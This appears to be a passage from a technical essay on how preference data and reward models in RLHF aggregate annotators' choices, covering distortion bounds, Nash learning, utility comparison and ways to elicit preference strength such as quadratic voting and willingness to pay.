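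Developers can also assign weights to prompts, for instance by counting every medical prompt ten times. This accounts for some subjects mattering more than others, but two answers to a medical prompt may differ in whether the dose they recommend is fatal, or only in a comma. To separate these cases, the weight would have to depend on how much better one answer is than the other, which is what preference strength measures.

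Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation prompts during a DPO run to show that such trade-offs happen in practice. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so the loss on every pair starts at $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A higher loss means that training made the chosen response less likely relative to the rejected one.

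The finding shows that training moved some answers in the wrong direction, but not that this was unavoidable. The model did not train on these validation prompts, and noisy labels or poor generalisation could also have produced the 27% error rate. A stronger test would check whether training could fix those errors without making other answers worse.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give a different reason to expect trade-offs. They treat a language model as a set of strategies and a rule that picks one for each prompt. There are far more possible prompts than the rule can distinguish, so the model must sometimes use the same strategy for prompts that need different ones.

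In a version of their example, a model cannot distinguish three prompts and has to answer all of them in the same way. The numbers for each prompt are utilities:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 of 6 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 of 6 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 of 6 |

The cautious strategy has the highest total utility but doesn't come first on any prompt. The direct strategy wins more comparisons because each of its two narrow victories counts as much as its clear defeat on prompt 3.

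Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any starting model and any training algorithm, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In the worst case, the best reachable model's average utility is higher than the trained model's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. Like Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, this result describes the worst case and doesn't estimate the loss in a typical training run.

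Their practical example of a cautious strategy is backtracking, in which a model stops to check and revise its reasoning. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Since both answers were always correct, the experiment could only measure the small disadvantage of backtracking when it isn't needed. It did not measure the benefit that would justify the strategy, which comes on questions where backtracking corrects a wrong answer.

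### Recovering strength from noisy choices

The theorem of Whitfill and Slocum assumes labels without noise, so asking the same question again would add nothing. Real annotators are inconsistent, and this could help. Suppose the probability of choosing the better response is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{utility gap}}{s}\right)$$

where $s$ is the amount of noise and is the same for every prompt. At $s = 1$, an improvement in style worth 0.2 wins 55% of repeated comparisons, while a medical fix worth 100 wins practically all of them. For someone who values the fix at only 0.1, it wins 52%. Ana and Ben would therefore produce different datasets, and the third step of the proof would fail.

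Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this in their setting. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of preference. Comparisons with noise of this form, repeated without limit, also reveal differences in reward, so annotators who make mistakes can provide more information than those who never do.

The reply requires developers to know how the noise depends on utility. Zhao and colleagues describe an alternative in which a response with utility $u_A$ beats one with utility $u_B$ with probability

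$$\frac{u_A}{u_A + u_B}$$

This also fits the Bradley–Terry model, with $\log u$ as the score. But utilities of 3 and 1 give a win rate of 75%, and so do utilities of 300 and 100, so no number of repeated comparisons would reveal that the second gap is a hundred times the first. Zhao and colleagues prove that under this kind of noise, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

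The amount of noise must also be the same across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum show that two reward functions represent the same preferences over models exactly when one equals the other times a positive constant that is the same for every prompt, plus an offset that can differ between prompts. Developers can therefore rank models without knowing $s$, as long as it doesn't vary. If annotators without medical training are ten times as noisy on medical prompts as on questions of style, the medical gaps will look ten times too small compared with the style gaps. This kind of error seems likely, since people choose less consistently when options are hard to compare, even when the stakes are high.

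Even with the right kind of noise, developers cannot directly measure very strong preferences. At $s = 1$, a response that is better by 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one that is better by 100 loses about once in $10^{43}$. Developers could instead build a chain of 50 steps from the worse response to the better one, where each response beats the previous one 88% of the time, and add up the gaps, but annotators would have to judge every step many times.

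Ordinary preference data fall far short of this. Most pairs receive a single judgment, and many systems discard the frequencies even when there are several, as Halpern and colleagues note. A reward model can still recover some of the missing information by pooling similar pairs, so standard RLHF does better than the theorem's worst case whenever people judge more consistently on the differences that matter more. But it cannot detect cases where they don't, such as the obvious typo and the wrong drug dose.

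Developers may not need to measure the strength of every preference. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which a fairly small number of numerical judgments, proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, keeps the loss within a constant factor. These judgments could measure the strength of a particular preference or flag especially poor responses. They must track true utility, however, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to collect judgments that do. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response.

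## Combining people who care to different degrees

The trade-offs that Whitfill and Slocum describe arise even if one person supplies every comparison. But real datasets pool answers from many annotators who disagree, and the reward model still gives each response a single score. Fitting that score combines their conflicting preferences, whether or not anyone chose a rule for doing so.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

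In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule that favours candidates who beat many rivals. The Borda score of a response $y$ is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to an alternative $y'$ drawn at random from the responses in the data:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Halpern and colleagues present a theorem showing that Bradley–Terry training follows this rule in an idealised case. If the developer knows the true win rate for every pair of responses to a prompt, and the reward model can give each response any score, the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

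The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one score brings no improvement. For the score of $y$, this requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for $y$ against a random alternative, and the right side is the actual win rate, which is the Borda score of $y$. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking alternatives by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

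Suppose annotators always vote for the response they rank higher, and they rank three responses as follows:

| Share of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 55% | A, B, C |
| 45% | B, C, A |

A beats each of the others 55% of the time, so its Borda score is 55%. B beats A 45% of the time and C every time, so its score is 72.5%. The fitted reward puts B 0.53 points above A and predicts that B would beat A 63% of the time, but B wins only 45%.

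B wins under the Borda rule because nobody ranks it last, while A is the favourite of 55% of annotators and the last choice of everyone else. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the rule favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support. This can be useful for finding compromises, but critics complain that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. The ranking would be the same whether the 55% loved A and could barely tolerate B or hardly noticed the difference between them.

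When developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, as many do, the reward model instead ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A wins both of its contests, so it now comes first.

The theorem also assumes that each response can be scored separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, the fitted reward can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. Minimizing the loss fits one set of weights to all the comparisons together, which can misrank a unanimous pair if that fits other comparisons better. This proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. Even when responses are scored separately, the Borda order depends on which alternatives are in the data, including near-duplicates of one answer.

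### When noise carries strength

When votes are noisy, the pooled win rate can partly reflect how strong people's preferences are. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A by a gap of $g$, while 40% prefer response B by a gap of 5. Each person votes once and picks their favourite with probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$. Assume for now that gaps can be compared between people, and define welfare as how good the outcome is for each person, averaged over the population. B's lead in welfare is then $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times g$.

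With $g = 1$, B's welfare is 1.4 higher than A's. A's supporters feel so weakly that 27% of them vote for B, which shifts 16 of every 100 votes from A to B. B's supporters almost never vote for A. B gets about 56% of the votes, so the reward model correctly ranks B above A even though most people prefer A.

With $g = 2$, B still leads in welfare by 0.8. But only 12% of A's supporters now vote for B, and A wins about 53% of the votes. The pooled votes pick the wrong response whenever $g$ lies between about 1.6 and 3.3.

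B's supporters can't change this result by caring more, because they already vote for B 99.3% of the time. If their gap rose from 5 to 50, B's share of the votes would grow by less than a third of a percentage point, while its lead in welfare would grow from 0.8 to 18.8. Win rates saturate, as they do for a single person, because nobody can cast more than one vote.

More noise would help, oddly enough. The table divides every gap by an amount of noise $s$ before applying the logistic curve:

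| $g$ | B's lead in welfare | B's votes, no noise | B's votes, $s = 1$ | B's votes, $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 40% | 56% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 40% | 47% | 52% |
| 4 | −0.4 | 40% | 41% | 49% |

Without noise, the vote is a headcount. With $s = 10$, the better response wins in all three rows, because the logistic curve is nearly straight near its centre, so doubling a small gap nearly doubles its effect. But the results are close. With $g = 2$, a developer would need about 2,700 votes for B to lead by two standard errors.

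### Why more votes cannot recover welfare

A developer who knows the shape of the noise can undo its effect for one person, whose repeated choices reveal the size of each gap, but not for a pooled win rate.

In the population with $g = 2$, A wins 53.1% of the votes even though B is better by 0.8 on average. A would also win 53.1% of the votes in a population where everybody prefers A by 0.125, and there A is better. If each person votes once and nobody records anything else, we couldn't tell the two populations apart even with infinitely many votes.

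Halpern and colleagues show that this problem arises for every noise curve except a straight line, where averaging the votes is as good as averaging the gaps. With any other curve, two populations can have the same average vote but different average gaps, even for a single prompt with two responses. So no training method that uses only pooled win rates can always find the response with the highest welfare.

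### How much welfare can be lost

A method that sometimes picks the wrong response may still do little harm. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible harm by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

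Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person makes noisy Bradley–Terry choices based on them. A parameter, here $\eta$, multiplies each utility difference before the logistic curve turns it into a probability. It describes how reliably people choose between an option with utility 1 and an option with utility 0. If a person would pick the worst possible option over the best one 1% of the time, $\eta$ is $\log 99$, about 4.6.

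If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

For large $\eta$ this is close to $\eta/2$. The bound for standard RLHF in the last column applies when there is no limit on how far training can move the policy, so that the policy always gives the response with the highest Borda score.

| Chance of picking the worst option over the best | $\eta$ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard RLHF |
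|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 12.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable, because reliable votes are closer to a headcount.

The proof of the lower bound uses a minority with strong feelings. With $\eta = 4.6$, suppose 2.3% of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The other 97.7% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.01. The majority barely cares, so it votes almost at random, and the minority, which nearly always votes for A, brings A to a 50% tie with each other response. All the other pairs are also tied at 50%. A has 2.3 times the average utility of any other response, but because every pair is tied, a method can only guess which response is A, and with many responses it will nearly always guess wrong.

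For standard RLHF with no limit on movement, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, which is twice the unavoidable amount. The upper bound in the table is the square of the unavoidable amount, so the distortion lies between these two bounds. Gölz and colleagues also point out that Chatbot Arena ranks models by the same calculation. Its top-ranked model could therefore be about $\eta$ times less useful, on average, than one it ranks lower.

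A limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model makes the worst case much worse. The proof uses three responses, with utilities like these for $\eta = 4.6$:

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.965 |

Suppose nearly every comparison in the data involves C. A beats C 4.3% of the time, and B beats it 4.4% of the time because of the minority. The majority's mild preference for A over B hardly affects these rates, because both are so far behind C. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although A is six times as good on average.

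This does no harm if training can move the policy to C. But if the starting model almost never writes C, and the limit on how far training can move the policy keeps it that way, training moves the policy to B rather than A. If people pick the worst option over the best only 0.1% of the time, the same construction makes A about 40 times as good as B, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the ratio can grow exponentially with $\eta$. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

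### A more favourable result for standard training

The example with C relies on comparisons between responses that look nothing like the starting model's own. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, annotators compare responses sampled from the starting model, so the compared responses should match the model's own. Gölz and colleagues did not settle what happens when they do.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, addresses this. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both this paper and the original. Like the original paper, it assumes that people disagree and make Bradley–Terry choices, but it adds two assumptions. First, the developer clips the rewards so that no score exceeds a set limit. Second, there is a bound on the mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and the responses the starting model writes, measured as the logarithm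 of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the two distributions.

Under these assumptions, and for penalty strengths in what *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls a representative range, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\eta$ times the bound on the mismatch. If there is no mismatch, it grows in proportion to $\eta$ alone, which is the best possible rate apart from a constant factor. A summary of the paper for general readers concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences.

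The two papers are compatible because Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch, and their exponential example needs an enormous one. The reply seems closer to ordinary practice when developers collect fresh comparisons from the model they are about to train. It is less reassuring for developers who reuse comparisons of other models' responses. It also does not remove the unavoidable loss. When $\eta$ is only 4.6, an unknown constant factor could matter as much as the growth rate.

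### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the unavoidable minimum exactly. It uses win rates directly instead of reward scores. Two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and a preference model predicts which response people would prefer. The goal of training is to find a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, usually by having the policy compete against versions of itself.

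For a single prompt with no limit on movement, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities over responses that wins or ties on average against any other such set. If one response beats each of the others by majority vote, the lottery gives it a probability of 1. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the lottery spreads its probability over all three, whereas a reward model would have to rank one of them first.

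The proof that Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion replaces the logistic curve with two straight lines. Let $L = 1/4$ be the slope of the curve at its centre, and let $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \frac12)/\eta$ be its average slope from 0 to $\eta$. Write $W$ for average utility. Because the curve lies between lines with these slopes, the win rate of any policy $\pi$ against any policy $\pi'$ satisfies

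$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,W(\pi) - \ell\,W(\pi')\big)$$

Let $\pi$ be the Nash policy and $\pi'$ the policy with the highest welfare. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy that training can reach, so the left side is at least 0. Therefore $W(\pi')/W(\pi)$ is at most $L/\ell$, which equals the unavoidable distortion. With $\eta = 4.6$, the slopes $L$ and $\ell$ are 0.25 and 0.107, and their ratio is 2.3. The argument works for any limit on movement, as long as the benchmark policy is subject to the same limit. The proof for the Borda rule uses the inequality twice, so its upper bound is the square of $L/\ell$.

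Nash learning still can't account for preference strength that the votes don't reflect. In the 60/40 example with $g = 2$, A wins 53% of the votes, so Nash learning also picks A, even though B's average utility is 1.67 times A's if each person's worse response has a utility of 0. The guarantee only limits the size of this mistake.

Losses on real preferences may be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people as utilities. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, trained several methods on these comparisons, and measured welfare on the ratings of people not in the training data. In the main test, the simulated voters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so their votes didn't show how strongly they preferred it. The theory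 offers no guarantee for such votes.

Brodkey and colleagues looked at six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups defined by age and coffee expertise. For each group, they compared the trained policy with the best fixed mix of coffees for that group. In the group that fared worst, the best mix was on average 1.28 times as good as the policy from Nash learning. The worst-off group did better when the four coffees were served at random, with a ratio of 1.12, and better still under a new method that takes people's group membership into account, with a ratio of 1.08. Nash learning raised welfare for the whole population but lowered it for several of the groups.

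These modest losses are encouraging, but they couldn't have been very large, because every policy had to stay fairly close to serving all four coffees equally often. In a second test, an AI model playing different personas rated six answers to why the sky is blue, two of them false. Choosing answers at random gave 1.74, Nash learning 1.36 and the group method 1.07.

### Comparing strength between people

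All these calculations add up different people's utilities. Many economists would object to this because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 changes none of their choices but makes that person count ten times as much in an average.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) defends adding utilities with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which set how much each person's utility counts in the sum. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 and dividing their weight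 by 10, for example, leaves the total unchanged.

The Bradley–Terry model implicitly fixes how one person's preference strength compares with another's. Gölz and colleagues, like Brodkey and colleagues, assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so one unit of strength is the gap at which any person picks their favourite 73% of the time. But some annotators are more careful than others. Suppose B's supporters in the 60/40 example prefer B by only 2, the same gap as A's supporters, but their choices are two and a half times less noisy. They would vote as if their gap were 5, and the developer would mistake their care for a stronger preference, even though A would have the higher welfare.

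The usual remedy is to normalise each person's scale, for instance by setting their worst option to 0 and their best to 1. With only two responses, this makes everybody's gap 1 and so removes all differences in strength between people. A then wins the 60/40 example however little its supporters care. People who think everyone should have equal influence may welcome that, but the normalised numbers no longer measure who has more at stake.

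With three or more responses, the outcome can depend on an option nobody wants. In the 60/40 example with $g = 2$, add a terrible response C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, original scale | 2 | 0 | −8 |
| 60%, normalised | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 40%, original scale | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 40%, normalised | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average, normalised | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0 |

Normalising makes A win by 0.6 to 0.4 without C, but adding C makes B win, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Another method scales each person's utilities to sum to 1, which penalises people who like several responses. Someone who likes one response gives it 1, and someone who likes two equally can give each only 0.5.

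Gölz and colleagues require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, so a person may use a small part of the range. Their example of the strong-feeling minority depends on this, because the majority's utilities never go above 0.01. If everyone had to use the full range, A would be a poor choice in that example. But normalising utilities does not remove distortion in general. Gölz and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which, even with everyone's utilities normalised, worst-case loss has the same square-root growth that Zhao and colleagues found for error-free comparisons.

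Choices alone don't determine how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, which supports the objection that preference strengths can't be compared between people. But that objection is a weak defence of ordinary pooled comparisons, because these also weigh people's preferences against each other, at a rate set by noise and by the limit of one vote each. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out a separate advantage of limiting people to yes-or-no votes, which is that nobody gains by exaggerating. Some comparisons between people are also hard to dispute, such as that a wrong drug dose for one person matters more than a misplaced comma for another.

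### Two answers from each annotator

Average utility ignores how the benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first. One egalitarian measure, Nash welfare, multiplies utilities instead of adding them. For two people, the first response gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ and the second gives $3 \times 1 = 3$. (Nash welfare is separate from Nash learning, although both are named after the mathematician John Nash.)

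One comparison per annotator can't show which response is the egalitarian choice. Suppose answers can be short or long, and formal or casual. Everybody has one wish about length and one about tone, and an answer has a utility of 1 plus the number of wishes it grants. Consider two populations:

- In the first, half the people want short, formal answers and half want long, casual ones.
- In the second, half want short, casual answers and half want long, formal ones.

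In the first population, a short, formal answer gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, while a short, casual answer gives everyone 2. In the second population, the short, formal answer gives everyone 2. An egalitarian developer would therefore want opposite answers in the two populations. But every possible comparison splits 50–50 in both, either because the two halves of the population prefer opposite answers or because everyone is indifferent and picks at random.

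Asking each person to make two comparisons, one that varies only the length and one that varies only the tone, separates the populations. With Bradley–Terry noise, 61% of the people who pick the short answer in the first population also pick the formal one, compared with 39% in the second. One answer per person would show only how popular each wish is, not which wishes go together in the same person.

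Halpern and colleagues report that this holds more generally when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Under mild further conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to determine how common each combination of weights is in the population. In some models, choices among three options can also provide this information. With it, a developer could optimize for any measure of welfare, including the plain average. However, real utilities may not be weighted sums of known features, and estimating a whole distribution would take far more data than estimating one reward.

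The extra answers help only if the developer knows which ones came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that even with two or more comparisons per person, their lower bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. Such methods include standard RLHF and Nash learning, which pool the answers. Annotators usually judge many pairs, so developers may already have the data they need, but the usual triples do not record who made each choice.

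## Asking people how strongly they prefer

Developers could ask annotators how strong their preferences are instead of inferring this from their choices. Whitfill and Slocum report that machine-learning researchers have mostly avoided asking because they fear the answers would be noisy, hard to calibrate and tiring to give. Survey researchers and economists have asked such questions for decades. Their methods differ mainly in how they give the numerical answers a common unit.

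### Rating scales and graded comparisons

On a Likert scale, which dates from 1932, respondents choose from a few ordered labels. In policy surveys they often do this in two steps, first saying whether they favour or oppose a proposal and then whether they do so a great deal, moderately or a little. A graded comparison applies the same idea to two AI responses, with labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better".

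The wording of the labels is the only basis for comparing these answers. If annotators all mean the same thing by "significantly better", whether they are judging a poem or a drug dose, the labels rank their preferences by strength, but don't show how much stronger one preference is than another. A developer who codes three labels as 1, 2 and 3 treats three slight improvements as worth one significant improvement. Coding them as 1, 3 and 10 fits the same answers, but makes a significant improvement worth ten slight ones.

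Graded comparisons have an advantage over separate ratings of each response. A harsh annotator rates both responses low, but this harshness cancels out when the annotator compares them directly. Graded comparisons are still affected by an annotator's habit of choosing labels that indicate a strong preference.

The top label also covers preferences of very different strengths. An annotator may call one response "significantly better" because it answers the question and another because it doesn't recommend a fatal dose. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) describes this problem in political surveys. People who care intensely about abortion rights choose the strongest label, but so do people who are only repeating their party's position. Respondents can choose it for every question, because a strong answer to one doesn't limit the answer to the next. Researchers often add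 a second question about how important the issue is to the respondent personally. This creates more categories, but respondents can still choose the strongest answer every time, and they differ in what they mean by "extremely important".

### Sliders

A slider lets people choose any point between two options. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) proposed one for comparing clips of simulated robots. Each end of the scale means an absolute preference for one clip, and 0.5 means no preference.

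A slider allows finer answers but has no unit, so people can still differ in how far they move it for the same preference. The position is also ambiguous, since a person who chooses 0.87 might mean that one clip is much better or that they are 87% sure it is better. Cao and colleagues train the reward model as if the number were a win rate. An answer of 0.87 then implies a reward gap of $\log(0.87/0.13)$, or 1.9, and an answer at either end implies an infinite gap.

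In four of five simulated tasks, robots earned more reward with slider labels than with labels limited to left, right or equal. But the slider labels seem to have come from a formula applied to the simulator's reward, not from people. The formula also depends on the better clip's reward, not on the gap between the two clips' rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a pair of clips worth 0.90 and 0.89 gets a label of 0.95, while a pair worth 0.30 and 0 gets 0.65. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether people can report preference strength on a slider.

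### A fixed budget of votes

Quadratic voting makes strong answers expensive. Each respondent receives a budget of credits and buys votes for or against several proposals. Casting $v$ votes on one proposal costs $v^2$ credits. With 100 credits and ten proposals, someone might answer like this:

| Proposal | Votes | Cost in credits |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter gun laws | 8 for | 64 |
| Border wall | 5 against | 25 |
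| Higher minimum wage | 3 for | 9 |
| Paid parental leave | 1 for | 1 |
| Federal spending cap | 1 against | 1 |
| Five other proposals | 0 | 0 |

A ninth vote for gun laws would take another 17 credits. The respondent could free up those credits by cutting the votes against the wall from five to three and giving up one of the single votes.

The square makes votes proportional to preference strength. Let $u_k$ be how strongly someone feels about proposal $k$, and suppose that one more vote is equally likely to matter on every proposal. The respondent then wants the largest possible $\sum_k u_k v_k$ that a budget of $B$ credits allows, and the best choice is

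$$v_k = u_k \sqrt{\frac{B}{\sum_j u_j^2}}$$

Under these assumptions, the respondent in the table feels 1.6 times as strongly about gun laws as about the wall. If every vote used one credit, the respondent would do best to put all 100 votes on gun laws, and the answers would show only the respondent's strongest concern.

Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, trace quadratic voting to a version in which people bought votes with real money. If voters agree on the chance that one more vote will change the result, quadratic pricing is the only pricing rule that leads to the outcome with the highest total utility. Later versions replaced money with equal budgets of credits so that wealthy people could not buy more influence.

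When everyone has the same budget, multiplying all of someone's $u_k$ by 10 leaves their votes unchanged, so the method can't distinguish a person who cares deeply about everything from one who hardly cares about anything. As with the normalised utilities in the previous section, everyone gets similar influence whatever they have at stake.

The votes also depend on which questions appear together. An annotator with ten pairs of responses that differ only in a typo could give each pair three votes, for 90 credits. Another annotator could do the same with ten pairs in which one response contains a dangerous medical error. The typo and the medical error would then appear equally important. To prevent this, developers could mix serious and trivial pairs in every batch, or include the same few reference pairs in each one.

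A budget can be too small to express what people want. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) tested ways of voting on local projects, one of which gave people five points to distribute. Of 180 voters, 33 complained that they had too few points to record their preferences accurately. Budgets also take more thought than scales. *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the mental effort that quadratic surveys require.

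### A randomised test against Likert scales

Cavaillé and colleagues tested whether the extra effort produces better measurements. In October 2018 they surveyed 3,551 American adults about ten policies. They randomly assigned each person to a Likert scale, a Likert scale followed by a question about personal importance, or quadratic voting with 100 credits.

They then gave respondents chances to act on their opinions. If people who report strong preferences really have them, they should be more willing to give up money or effort. All respondents entered a lottery for \$100 prizes and decided how much of the prize they would donate, if they won, to a group for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them took part in two more tasks. In one, they could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. In the other, they decided how much lottery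 money to give another participant, and could change the amount after learning that this person had supported immigration and opposed gun control.

For each survey method, the researchers estimated how much behaviour changed from the bottom of the scale to the top, in standard deviations. The table shows how much larger this change was than with the Likert scale alone, with standard errors in brackets:

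| Behaviour | Quadratic voting | Likert plus importance |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.10) |
| Donation on immigration | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.10) |
| Length of letter on abortion | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.17) |
| Length of letter on minimum wage | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.08 (0.19) |
| Reduction in gift, in dollars | 0.46 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.33) |
| Reduction in gift, as a share | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.33) |

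The standard deviation of donations on gun control was about \$34, so the 0.59 in the first row equals about \$20. Quadratic voting clearly beat the plain Likert scale on both donations, on the abortion letters and on one of the two measures of the gift. It clearly beat the Likert scale with the importance question only on donations on gun control.

Cavaillé and colleagues write that quadratic voting's coefficients were at least twice as large as the Likert scale's on all four outcomes from the second round. The minimum-wage result doesn't seem to fit, because the two coefficients differed by only 0.03 and they describe the Likert coefficients as substantial throughout.

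Part of the advantage may also come from how the researchers measured it. Few respondents bought seven or more votes on one proposal, which counted as the end of the quadratic scale, whereas many chose the strongest Likert label. When answers cluster near the middle of a scale, the same correlation with behaviour produces a larger change in behaviour from one end of the scale to the other. The researchers report that noise rose along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed roughly stable.

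The extra detail can still be useful. Almost everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women on the Likert scale, so women's and men's answers hardly differed. With quadratic voting, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes cast for equal pay. Apart from a 90-second instruction video, quadratic voting took respondents about as long as the Likert scale with the importance question. However, 6% dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods.

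The researchers suggest that the importance question may be enough for less politicised issues. Most comparisons between AI responses probably fit that description, because annotators have no party line to repeat. The study doesn't show whether the benefit came from the quadratic rule or from making people consider all ten issues together.

### Willingness to pay

Money is a unit that doesn't depend on which other questions are in the batch. Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, some undergraduates and some freelancers with labelling experience, to judge more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and a dataset that Anthropic published. Annotators put the better response on top and entered the most they would pay to receive it instead of the worse one. For some items, they stated the value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They estimated that giving these values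 took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response.

In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the prompt asked about common data structures. One response explained several of them, and the other was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both responses correctly explained what a nuclear family is, but one was more formal and informative.

Dollar amounts are comparable across prompts if \$5 is worth five times as much to the annotator as \$1, which seems reasonable for small sums. They are less comparable between people, because a dollar matters more to someone with little money. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of that annotator's amounts.

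Nobody actually paid the amounts they stated, so the answers may show what economists call hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they really pay. Whitfill and Slocum think this gap is usually not large, and cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues. If annotators doubled every amount, the ratios would stay the same and no harm would be done. But suppose an annotator would really pay \$10 to correct a medical error and \$1 to improve the style of an answer, yet says \$15 and \$5. Four style improvements would then outweigh the medical correction.

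The question was hypothetical in another way, because the annotators hadn't written the prompts and mostly had no use for the answers. For example, an annotator without diabetes would have to imagine what correct advice is worth to someone who has it.

To train a reward model on these data, Whitfill and Slocum minimise the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

where $w$ is the amount the annotator would pay to replace response $y$ with $y'$. If the annotator would pay 6, the loss reaches its minimum when the reward gap is 6. The Bradley–Terry loss would keep falling as the gap grew. When both responses start with the same score, a pair worth 6 pulls on the scores 30 times as hard as a pair worth 0.2, so training concentrates on the pairs with more at stake.

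The same change works for DPO, and Whitfill and Slocum call the resulting method cardinal DPO. They prove that a reward model trained on accurate amounts for all possible pairs would lead to the developer's favourite model, which comparisons alone cannot guarantee.

Squared error also handles disagreement differently from pooled votes, because it is minimised when the gap equals the average of the stated amounts. In the previous section's 60/40 example with $g = 2$, A won the vote, but the average amount would favour B by 0.8, which equals B's lead in welfare. The average matches welfare only if the amounts are comparable between people.

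The checks on the labels are less reassuring than Whitfill and Slocum suggest. Annotators agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set, and each training item had a single annotator. The model trained on amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. But the researchers had scaled the amounts to the same spread as Bradley–Terry rewards. Predictions with the same spread as the amounts but no relation to them have about twice the squared error of predicting no difference for every pair. Predicting smaller differences could therefore account for most of the improvement.

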